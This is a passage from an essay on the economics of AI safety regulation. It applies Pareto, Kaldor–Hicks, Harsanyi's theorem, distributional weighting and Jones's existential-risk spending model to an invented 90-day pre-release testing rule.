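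### Vetoes and the status quo

When a measure affects many parties, at least one will probably lose. Suppose a rule affects 10,000 companies and people, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of gaining from it. The chance that all of them gain is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If an appraiser finds one party that is worse off, the rule isn't a Pareto improvement, but it could still be a good idea.

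Requiring a Pareto improvement also favours the status quo, so the outcome can depend on which policy was in place first. Without compensation, a government bound by this requirement could neither introduce the original 90-day rule nor repeal it once it was law.

Some writers have nevertheless defended a requirement of unanimous consent. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only with close to unanimous support. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost will leave everyone better off, as the $34 levy on non-users does for the 90-day rule. Wicksell's requirement would push the government to look for such an arrangement, and it would stop a majority from making a minority pay for things that only the majority wants.

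Requiring unanimity gives every party a veto. The developer needs $6 billion to be no worse off, but non-users gain $25 billion from the rule before any levy. After paying the users their $2.5 billion, non-users could give the developer up to $22.5 billion and still not lose. A developer with a veto can hold out for most of that, and so can anyone else whose consent is required. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the party would be worse off. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, makes a related distinction between votes and preferences, because people can all vote strategically for the same candidate even when some of them prefer another.

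James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to limit this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Requiring more people to consent to a decision lowers the risk that others will impose a loss on you, but reaching agreement then takes more time and bargaining. They argued that a sensible person would accept less than unanimity for ordinary decisions and insist on it mainly when choosing the decision procedure. In the case of AI, everyone might agree in advance that a regulator should adopt any rule whose total gains exceed its total losses, because they expect to win more often than they lose. This works well for people whose gains and losses even out over many decisions. A leading AI developer has less reason to agree, because the rules will probably burden it repeatedly.

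### When nobody knows who will benefit

An appraiser of safety measures nearly always needs the *ex ante* version of the Pareto criterion, which looks at people's prospects before the outcome is known. Under the 90-day rule with the levy, each non-user pays $34 for a reduction in risk worth $100. The rule saves about 2,500 of the 250 million non-users, and the rest end up $34 poorer without benefiting. Even this rule would therefore have almost 250 million losers if the appraiser judged only by final outcomes, although it has none when judged by prospects. Fire brigades and vaccines would fail a test based on final outcomes for the same reason.

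But the ex ante version also has a serious problem. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one child full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get full sight. The risky medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so the ex ante Pareto principle recommends it.

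Teresa cares especially about whoever is worst off. She would choose the safe medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky child, and also if she knew that it would be Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that when you can tell full information would lead you to the same choice in every case, you should make that choice now. So Teresa should give the safe medicine, even though the risky one offers each child better prospects.

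Someone who cares only about total well-being can resist this argument, because the risky medicine has the larger total, 1.65 compared with 1.6. John Harsanyi's theorem shows a close connection between ex ante Pareto and such totals. Another reply is that an equal chance of full sight is itself a form of fairness, which makes the unequal result less bad. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that, if this is right, it could make the risky medicine the better choice. Contractualists, who ask whether a rule is justifiable to each person, have a related dispute about whether to judge the rule by prospects or by outcomes.

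The argument also has a limit that matters for AI. It works only if Teresa can tell in advance what she would choose with full information, and she can't if everyone gains or loses together.

Suppose a 90-day wait costs every resident $110 and cuts each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, a benefit worth $100 to each. Everyone's prospects are better without the wait. If the danger is a series of separate accidents that would kill about 3,000 people, a fully informed official would know that those people will die without the wait and that saving them would cost everyone else $110 each. An official who gives enough priority to the worst off would order the wait, whoever the 3,000 turned out to be. But if the danger is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an AI system kills everyone, a fully informed official would order the wait only in the rare case where the disaster was coming, even though the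 expected number of deaths is again 3,000. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument therefore gives a reason to go beyond ex ante Pareto for scattered harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice, but not for extinction.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle's usual definition is incomplete, because a person's prospects depend on how we pick the person out. Without the wait, "resident number 4,017" has a tiny chance of dying, while "the first resident whom the model will kill" is certain to die, yet they may be the same person. On a stricter reading, which the paper finds more promising, a policy has to improve people's prospects however we pick them out. Skipping the wait would then no longer count as better for everyone, and the conflict with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would largely disappear.

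### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far, everyone has used the same probabilities. But people who disagree about a risk can all expect to gain from the same arrangement, even though they can't all be right. Suppose an AI laboratory is 90% sure that its new model will pass a safety test, and a critic is 90% sure that it will fail. They bet $10 million on the result. The table shows their gains and losses in millions of dollars.

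| | Model passes | Model fails | What each party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | +10 | −10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 |
| Critic | −10 | +10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +16 |

Judged by each party's own beliefs, the bet is an ex ante Pareto improvement. But it only transfers $10 million from one party to the other, and the $16 million of expected gains comes entirely from their disagreement about the test.

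Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people agree on what to do but disagree on the reasons. In his example, a poor country can have a free bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour if its people want one. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the others because they expect a little extra convenience and hardly any change. Mongin argues that whoever is paying for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a good reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons conflict and their shared preference adds nothing to those reasons.

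Two parties can both expect to gain from a measure because they disagree about what it will do, even if no money changes hands. Suppose a law allows a model to be released only if it passes an official test. The laboratory supports the law because it expects the model to pass, and a critic supports it because he expects the test to block the release. The test may still provide useful information, but the appraiser shouldn't count both parties' expected gains as benefits, because only one of the outcomes can happen.

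Even agreement on a decision procedure can be spurious. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of a proposal both accept a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. This is a problem for Buchanan and Tullock's argument, which uses unanimous agreement on procedures to justify decisions that leave some people worse off.

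One solution is to ask whether a single set of beliefs could make the arrangement good for everyone. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose this as an extra condition on top of unanimous preference. They point out that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken, whereas tastes can't be wrong. If *p* is the probability that the model passes, the laboratory's expected gain from the bet is 20*p* − 10 and the critic's is 10 − 20*p*. Each is the negative of the other, so no value of *p* gives both a gain, and the bet fails the condition.

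The condition allows some deals between people who disagree. Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) gives the example of a start-up whose founders are much more optimistic than its investors. The investment meets the condition if there is some belief under which both sides would profit. The 90-day rule with a levy slightly above $34 also meets it. The developer gets back more than it loses whether or not the tests work, so it gains even if it thinks they are pointless. If the tests lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, residents gain too.

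This condition is weak because it requires only that there be a shared belief under which everyone gains. The rule passes even if everyone gains only on the assumption that testing prevents a million deaths, so an appraiser should still ask whether anyone has reason to believe that. It doesn't help much if people merely accept the same range of possible probabilities, because *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can still arise.

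A stricter fix would count unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show that a restriction of this kind lets a society combine its members' beliefs and values by taking a weighted sum of each. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, when beliefs differ, a society that follows the standard theory of rational choice and respects every unanimous preference ends up with a kind of dictatorship.

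But even people who agree on the probabilities can all be wrong. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same reasoning applies to AI laboratories. Suppose one model in a hundred has a dangerous flaw, and two laboratories each find it in their own model and tell only the regulator. Each is 99% sure that the other's model is fine, so both agree that an industry-wide rule is unnecessary. The regulator has heard from both and knows they are wrong. If the laboratories had told each other, they would have changed their minds. This is a good argument for the reporting duties that Winter and Bullock recommend, and a reason not to rely on the industry's agreement where companies keep their test results secret.

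Disagreement about AI risk makes spurious unanimity especially likely. Mongin proves that, in the standard theory, any difference between two people's probabilities is enough to create such cases if they rank two outcomes in opposite ways. Disputes over AI have both features, and the differences are large. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new data centres and warns that superintelligent AI could threaten the human race. It replies that a moratorium would be disastrous for the human race. People on the two sides could easily support the same one-year official study, each expecting it to prove the other side wrong. AI also has no long record of disasters and near misses, as aircraft do, to bring their estimates together.

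Some of the support for radical optionality may be of this kind. Bullock says that most worldviews should prefer it to the status quo, including the view that AI needs much stricter rules. But someone who holds that view may support it as a step towards those rules, while a company supports it as a way to avoid them, so at least one of them will be disappointed. The proposal can still pass the shared-belief test. If both accept a 10% chance of a crisis whether or not the government prepares, the company expects to save $400 million and the public expects a better rule. The appraiser should do this calculation for any measure that both sides support, using the same probabilities for everyone, and then repeat it with other sets of probabilities. If no plausible set leaves every party better off, their agreement isn't evidence that everyone gains.

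## Adding up gains and losses in money and in welfare

Without compensation, the 90-day rule leaves the developer and its users worse off, so its supporters have to argue that the total gains exceed the total losses. Governments usually add up gains and losses in money. This works fairly well for the 90-day rule, but a money total can give contradictory results for larger measures, and it gives rich people's preferences more weight than poor people's.

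### How well the tests have to work

The wait costs $13.5 billion: $6 billion for the developer and $150 for each of 50 million users. The benefit depends on how much the tests lower the risk of death, which is probably the figure the appraiser knows least about. It therefore helps to work backwards. If the tests lower each resident's risk by *r*, they prevent 300 million × *r* expected deaths, worth $10 million each. The rule breaks even when

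300,000,000 × *r* × $10,000,000 = $13,500,000,000,

so *r* is 0.0000045, or 4.5 in a million. That is 1,350 expected deaths across the country. The example assumed a reduction of 10 in a million, so the tests could be less than half as effective and the rule would still pass.

The appraiser now only has to judge whether the true reduction is above or below 4.5 in a million, which is easier than estimating it. Someone who thinks the tests have a 50% chance of working as assumed, and otherwise do nothing, expects a reduction of 5 in a million and should narrowly support the rule. Someone who puts the chance at 40% should oppose it. If each expected death is valued at $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure, the break-even reduction falls to about 3.2 in a million and both should support the rule.

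The result also depends on timing, because the costs of a wait come immediately but some of the benefits may come years later, and appraisers reduce later amounts by a yearly discount rate. Graham and Noe (2026), two former White House regulatory officials, report that US agencies have gone back to presenting results at both 3% and 7%, after a short period when the guidance set a single rate of 2%. If the whole $30 billion benefit came 12 years after the wait, it would be worth $21 billion today at 3%, and the rule would pass, but at 7% it would be worth only $13.3 billion, and the rule would just fail.

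### When the existing situation always wins

A money total also depends on whether the appraiser asks people what they would pay or what they would accept. In another invented example, before a safety rule is adopted, the public would pay $80 million for it and developers would want $100 million to accept it. Once the rule is in force, the public would want $120 million to give it up and developers would pay $70 million to end it.

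If there is no rule, the public's $80 million doesn't cover the $100 million that developers want, so introducing the rule fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. If the rule already exists, the developers' $70 million doesn't cover the $120 million that the public wants, so repealing it fails as well. Under this test, the country therefore keeps whichever situation it started with.

The gap between the public's two figures has ordinary causes. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. People also tend to value something more once they have it, especially if money can't buy a close substitute. Nobody can buy private protection from a danger that affects a whole country. The gap should be smaller for a company, since it cares about profit either way. But after it has hired testers and built laboratories, it may offer little to end the rule, because it has already paid most of the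 cost.

*The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) separates the Kaldor–Hicks test into its two original versions, which give different results in this example. In Kaldor's version, the rule passes only if its supporters could fully compensate its opponents. Their $80 million is too little, so it fails. In Hicks's version, the rule fails only if its opponents could pay its supporters enough to go without it. The developers' $70 million is too little for that, so the rule passes.

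Using the same kind of figure for both sides would remove the problem here. The public would pay more than developers would ($80 million against $70 million) and would also want more in return ($120 million against $100 million), so the rule has a positive total on either measure. But that total would no longer show that the gainers could compensate the losers, because developers want $100 million and the public would pay only $80 million.

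The better way to choose is to settle who has a right to what. If residents are entitled to the testing, the appraiser should ask how much they would accept to lose it. In practice, appraisers mostly value safety by willingness to pay, partly because people give very high and erratic answers when asked what they would accept. Relying on willingness to pay probably makes safety rules look less valuable than they are, particularly when a government is considering repealing one.

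### A change that passes in both directions

A change and its reversal can also both pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Imagine an economy with two people and two goods, computing time (X) and security testing (Y). A new rule moves engineers from producing X to producing Y. The economy has two units of X and one of Y without the rule (state A), and one unit of X and two of Y with it (state B). The table gives each person's units of X, then of Y.

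| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| State B | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| State B, if person 2 gives person 1 a unit of Y | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| State A, if person 1 gives person 2 a unit of X | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Both people would most like to have one unit of each good, (1, 1). Person 1 ranks (2, 0) above (1, 0), and Person 2 ranks (0, 2) above (0, 1).

In moving from A to B, person 1 loses a unit of X and person 2 gains a unit of Y. The move passes the compensation test because person 2 could hand over the extra Y. Person 1 would then have one of each, which is better than what they had in A, and person 2 would be exactly as well off as in A. If the goods are divisible, person 2 could keep a small part of the extra Y and both would gain.

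Moving back from B to A takes a unit of Y from person 2 and gives person 1 an extra unit of X. If person 1 handed over the extra X, person 2 would have one unit of each, which is better than two units of Y, and person 1 would be as well off as in B. The move back therefore passes the compensation test too.

This happens because the test compares what people actually have before a change with what they could have after it. In both states each person has only one of the goods and would like both, so some way of sharing out the other state's goods is always better than what they have now.

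Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass only if reversing it would fail. This removes the contradiction but leaves the appraiser without a verdict in this example. In 1955 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that even this stricter test can rank several policies in a circle. Glick and Lozada complain that hardly any law and economics textbooks mention such problems. Their paper also attacks the field's free-market politics, but the logic of the example doesn't depend on whether they are right about that.

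A reversal is unlikely for most AI rules, because it requires changes large enough to affect relative prices or how much people want one good compared with another. A cost of $150 per user won't do that, but a cap on the country's total computing power or a ban on using AI in a large share of jobs might. Wages and prices could then change across the whole economy, and the money total could depend on whether the appraiser used prices from before or after the measure.

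### Do losses even out over time?

Even if the money total is reliable, the people who lose from a change may not see why they should accept it. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a government makes every change that passes the test, there is a strong probability that almost everyone will be better off after a long enough time. People who lose from one change would gain from others, so the government wouldn't need to compensate them each time.

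For example, suppose each policy has a 60% chance of making a person $100 better off and a 40% chance of making them $100 worse off. After one policy, 40% of people are worse off. After ten, about 17% are worse off overall, and after a hundred, fewer than 2% are, even though nobody has received compensation.

This requires many policies of similar size, with gains and losses that fall more or less at random. That may be close enough to true for ordinary users of AI. A user who is $50 worse off because of the 90-day rule also benefits from rules on food, cars and medicines, and any one of those could easily be worth more than $50.

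Hicks's defence is much less plausible for the leading developer, which would probably lose repeatedly. Waits for four models would cost it $24 billion. The company also gains from other policies, such as government contracts and publicly funded research, but anyone using the defence would have to show that these gains come close to $24 billion. A small developer that goes bankrupt during its first wait can't gain from later policies.

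Some AI measures are also rare and hard to reverse. If a licensing system locks in today's leading companies, the developers it shuts out suffer one large loss, and there may never be another policy of that size to make up for it. Similarly, if a government skips the tests to save money and an accident kills people, the victims can't gain from anything it does later. (After an extinction there would be no later policies at all.)

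Losses may also fall on the same people systematically rather than by chance. Suppose a regulator has to decide each year which of two medical AI systems to test first. The patients who use one system are rich and would pay $300 each for earlier testing. The same number of poor patients use the other system and would pay $100 each. If the regulator decides by adding up these amounts, it will always test the rich patients' system first, so the poor patients will wait every year and their losses will accumulate.

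### What Harsanyi proved

To avoid this, the appraiser has to measure well-being as well as money, which requires the comparisons between people that Robbins thought economics couldn't supply. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 suggests that these comparisons are hard to avoid, even for people who would rather rely on Pareto improvements.

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility. This means giving every possible outcome a number, its utility, and averaging the numbers according to how likely the outcomes are. He assumed that the government does the same, with utilities of its own. He also assumed an ex ante Pareto condition: the government is indifferent between two prospects if everyone else is, and prefers one if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. He proved that the government must then rank prospects by a weighted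 sum of individual utilities,

*W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ*,

with positive weights.

The central step of the proof starts from the assumption that the government is indifferent whenever everyone else is, so its utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities from the two prospects, and the government's is halfway between its own two. So if every individual utility moves halfway from one value to another, the government's must too. Only a straight-line function has this property, and a straight-line function of several utilities is a weighted sum plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

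Other ways of combining utilities can conflict with what everyone wants. In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example of the two children, Teresa refuses the medicine that offers each child better prospects because she is especially concerned for whoever is worst off.

Anyone who accepts the ex ante Pareto condition and wants a consistent ranking of all risky options has to add up welfare as a weighted sum, which will sometimes favour a rule that leaves a developer worse off. One way to avoid this conclusion is to refuse to rank options that help some people and hurt others, but that gives no verdict on most AI measures. Another is to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, as many prioritarians and opponents of adding up benefits across people do.

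Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted total the same. Equal weights are meaningful only after the appraiser has put everyone's well-being on a common scale. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but people who disagree about AI risk use different ones.

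### Giving more weight to a poorer person's dollar

One common way to build such a scale uses income. A *distributional weight* is a multiplier that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. The US government adopted this formula in 2023:

*weight = (income ÷ median income)^(−1.4)*

The formula assumes that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the richer they are. When income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4%, and economists call the 1.4 an elasticity. Someone with twice the median income gets a weight of about 0.38, and someone with half the median income gets about 2.64.

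Suppose a measure gives $200 to a person with twice the median income and imposes a $100 cost on a person with half the median income. In money, the gain is $100 larger than the loss, so the measure passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. With weights, the gain counts as 76 and the loss as 264, so the measure fails the weighted test. It fails at any elasticity above 0.5. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for the elasticity, based on a recent review of the evidence.

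The exact elasticity matters more for very high and very low incomes. These weights assume a median household income of $75,000, close to the American figure in 2022.

| Household income | Weight at 1.2 | Weight at 1.4 | Weight at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| $50,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| $75,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| $400,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
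| $1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

A developer's losses can almost disappear under this method. If the leading developer's $6 billion loss fell entirely on people with incomes of $1 million, it would count as about $160 million at an elasticity of 1.4. Preventing 16 expected deaths would be enough to justify it, compared with 600 if all dollars counted equally. (The formula works only for small changes, so it understates a loss that takes away much of someone's fortune.)

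Acland is more worried that very high weights could make the poorest people's interests outweigh everyone else's. He keeps all weights between 0.2 and 5, and accepts that these limits are arbitrary. At the minimum weight of 0.2, the $6 billion loss would count as $1.2 billion.

For the 90-day rule, the result depends on who uses the model. Suppose the developer's loss falls on people with four times the median income, and the appraiser applies weights to the costs but not to the lower risk of death. The rule's total rises from $16.5 billion to $26.3 billion if the users have twice the median income, but falls to −$5.8 billion if they have a third of the median income. So weighting doesn't always favour safety rules, and it counts heavily against a delay if poor people depend on the model, perhaps for medical or legal advice that they couldn't otherwise afford.

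Acland argues that the calculations are practical for many agencies. The analyst divides the affected people into income bands, estimates how much of each cost and benefit falls on each band, multiplies those amounts by the band's weight and adds up the results. If the analyst uses income before tax and benefits, poor people look poorer than they are and their weights are too high. Errors also arise from using the weight at the middle of a band, which is too low. For incomes spread evenly from $25,000 to $75,000, the middle weight is 1.76, but the average is about 2.07. Detailed data on individual households avoid much of this, though the analyst still needs a sample that resembles the people affected.

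The elasticity is harder to defend. Economists estimate it partly from how people save and buy insurance, which shows how much less an extra dollar matters to a person when they are richer. But applying it to two different people requires assuming that they would get about the same well-being from the same income. Robbins would have called that an ethical assumption. That assumption still seems more reasonable than treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, as a government in effect does if it bases its decision on a money total alone.

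### Poorer people's safety

Combining weights with a single value of a statistical life causes a separate problem. Hemel's *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* gives the example of a safety standard that costs $9 per car and saves one life for every million cars. At $10 million per life saved, the benefit is $10 per car, so the standard passes a cost-benefit test. But poorer buyers may not be willing to pay $9 for it, because they need the money more for other things.

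Suppose a safety standard costs each buyer $9, and a poor buyer would pay $5 for the extra safety while a rich buyer would pay $20. By their own judgement, the poor buyer loses $4 and the rich buyer gains $11. An analyst who values the safety at $10 for both will record a $1 gain for each and give the poor buyer's gain a higher weight. The standard will then seem to help the poor buyer more than the rich one, even though the poor buyer is worse off by their own judgement.

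The same thing happened when Hemel examined a real rule, the 2014 US requirement for rearview cameras in new cars. The rule had net costs for poorer groups and net benefits for richer ones when he let the value of safety vary with income, and the reverse when he used one value for everybody. Hemel concludes that it makes practical sense to count everyone's dollars and lives equally, partly because of the message a government would send by putting a lower figure on poor people's lives. The 2023 US guidance tried to avoid the difficulty by not applying its weights to risks of death.

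The levy that turned the 90-day rule into a Pareto improvement has a similar weakness, since it was based on the assumption that everyone values the lower risk at $100. If willingness to pay is proportional to income and a person with the median income would pay $100, someone with a third of that income would pay only about $33. A $34 levy would leave that person slightly worse off by their own judgement. Charging richer residents more and poorer residents less would solve this.

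### The US guidance and its withdrawal

In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added the weights to Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Using them was optional. Britain's Treasury already allowed something similar.

OMB received 4,498 public comments on its draft, and a contractor chose nine outside experts to review it (OMB, 2023). OMB's explanation of the final version quotes general praise from several of them, including the economist Kip Viscusi, who had nevertheless advised dropping the weights. Blomquist (2025), who was one of the nine, writes in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that the reviewers mostly thought the changes on distribution ill-advised.

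Economists outside the review were also divided. Shrader and Mechanick (2026) report in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* that large groups of academic economists supported the 2023 revisions, and that weighting of this kind is standard in modern economic models of welfare. Specialists in traditional cost–benefit analysis liked many of the other changes but opposed the weights, and all past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them.

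The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), a January executive order, told OMB to revoke its 2023 guidance and restore the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). The 2023 version had applied to ordinary final rules only since 1 January 2025, though it had covered proposed rules for longer. While at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024, Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

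Shrader and Mechanick point out that the 2003 version gives little guidance on distribution. An agency proposing the 90-day rule today would probably report the $16.5 billion total, counting every dollar equally, and describe separately who gains and who loses.

A different document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending. OMB revised it in 2023 to include the same weights and still listed that version on its website in May 2026. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit Cost Analysis* defends the change, arguing that analyses under the old version could fail to maximise welfare and could be very inequitable. An agency may therefore have official weights for deciding whether to pay for AI testing, but not for deciding whether to make developers pay for it.

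Some recent analyses leave out part of the money total. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency repealed tighter limits on toxic emissions from power plants after estimating how much money companies would save but giving no figure for the effects on health. A similar analysis of the 90-day rule would report a cost of $13.5 billion and no figure for the benefit. Environmental groups and several states are challenging the repeal in court. Shrader and Mechanick note, however, that the Trump administration has extended the requirement for cost–benefit analysis to more agencies.

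### Should taxes do the redistributing instead?

Many economists accept that a dollar matters more to a poor person but still don't want agencies to use weights. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School made the best-known argument for this position in 1994. They said governments should choose legal rules for their efficiency and use income taxes and benefits to help the poor.

The version of the 90-day rule with poor users shows the appeal of this. If the users have a third of the median income, the weighted total is −$5.8 billion, so an appraiser who relies on weights will reject the rule. But the government could keep the rule and use the $34 levy to compensate the developer and users. Most non-users would still gain after paying the levy, and they would lose that gain if the rule were rejected.

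Kaplow and Shavell argued that a rule that favours the poor discourages people from earning more, just as taxes do, because people lose some of the rule's advantages as their incomes rise. Helping the poor through the rule instead of through taxes therefore does not avoid this problem, and it also produces a worse decision about whatever the rule regulates. In the example, the country would have less safety as well as weaker incentives to work.

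Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains how to estimate the effect of a redistributive rule on work. In an invented example, a person earns $100,000 and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after tax. A rule that gives more to poorer people reduces the reward for earning an extra dollar by 1%, as if the person kept only 59.4 cents. If taxable income falls by 0.25% for every 1% fall in that reward, this person earns $250 less, and at a 40% tax rate the government loses $100.

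Hemel counts the $100 as the loss to society because the worker was already nearly indifferent between slightly more work and slightly more leisure. The 2023 guidance let agencies count the benefits of redistribution without mentioning this loss, and Hemel warned that courts might overturn rules because of that omission.

However, some rules that favour poorer people don't discourage work. Hemel's example is a minimum distance between rows of aeroplane seats. Tall people earn more on average, so abolishing such a minimum would help poorer people overall. It wouldn't discourage work, because earning more doesn't make people taller. Likewise, a safety rule that mainly protects people with a particular illness won't affect how much they work, even if most of them are poor.

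A more basic objection is that the taxes may never change. An agency that writes safety rules usually has no power to tax, and the legislature may not agree on a tax change. If nobody is going to compensate the poor users, the choice is between an uncompensated rule and no rule, and the weighted total is a better guide to that choice. Defenders of Kaplow and Shavell can answer that elected legislators should decide how much to redistribute, and that legislators may later change taxes to cancel out whatever an agency does. This answer is more convincing for a measure like the 90-day rule than for a minor regulation, because the legislature has to pass the 90-day rule anyway and can include the levy in the same law.

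The purpose of some rules is to redistribute. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke, 2023) notes that the US Congress often leaves agencies to decide who is eligible for healthcare, housing and food assistance. It makes little sense for such an agency to leave redistribution to taxes and benefits when its own rule is part of the benefits system. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes a similar argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want such rules exempted from the White House's requirements. Few AI safety measures have this purpose, though a rule on which small developers get free safety testing would.

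Income taxes are also an imprecise way to compensate people. Two people with the same income pay roughly the same tax, even if the wait cost one of them $150 and the other nothing. Kaplow and Shavell were concerned with the gap between rich and poor, which income tax can narrow. Compensating a particular developer and its users for their losses requires a separate payment.

Finally, no income tax covers the whole world. If US export controls reduce the incomes of people in China, or a delay in the United States keeps a useful model from clinics in poor countries, American taxes won't automatically make up for it. An appraiser who counts foreigners therefore has a stronger reason to weight their gains and losses than to weight those of people at home.

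## Counting the risk of catastrophe

The 90-day rule prevents 3,000 expected deaths in a country of 300 million people. If those deaths would come from scattered accidents, an appraiser can treat the rule like any other safety regulation. But many people who worry about AI fear that it could kill almost everyone. By the same method, at $10 million per expected death, the lives of all 300 million residents are worth $3,000 trillion, so each one-in-a-million chance that they all die counts as a $3 billion loss. The wait costs $13.5 billion, so it breaks even if it lowers the chance of that disaster by 4.5 in a million, which is the same break-even point as before.

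The decision now depends almost entirely on how likely the appraiser thinks the disaster is. An appraiser who believes that the new model has a 1% chance of killing everyone should approve the wait if it removes at least one part in 2,200 of that risk. If the appraiser puts the chance at one in a million, they should reject the wait however well it works, because removing the whole risk would be worth only $3 billion.

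### What a 1% risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones does this calculation for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million and gets $100,000 per person. US income per head is about $85,000 a year, so avoiding the risk is worth more than a year's income to the average American. The $100,000 is a one-time amount for protecting the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost over that time and pay 5% to 10% of their income each year.

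For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. He doesn't argue that this was the right amount. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

The simple multiplication has a weakness. The $10 million figure is meant for small payments, and a person who has already given up a tenth of their income needs the remaining dollars more. Jones therefore builds a model in which each further dollar of safety spending hurts more than the last. A representative person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, ten years in the central case, everyone dies with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises. The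 person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

*u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV*

Here *u* is well-being from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and *β* discounts the future slightly. At the best level of spending, the last dollar takes away as much well-being from consumption as it adds through greater safety. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

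*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. The risk is 1%, and $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend roughly 1.8% of their income.

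In the full model's central case, half of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
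|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. In 65% of the runs, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of national income a year. The average was 8.1%, and none of these results count future generations.

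But in a third of the runs the best policy was to spend nothing. If spending is five times less effective than in the central case, the best level of spending drops from 15.8% to zero. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so the result is a good reason to take the question seriously but can't reliably guide the budget. The model also has only one kind of person, who both pays for safety and benefits from it, so it can't represent a burdened party. A large national benefit doesn't settle whether one developer should bear the cost.

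### Risking lives for higher incomes

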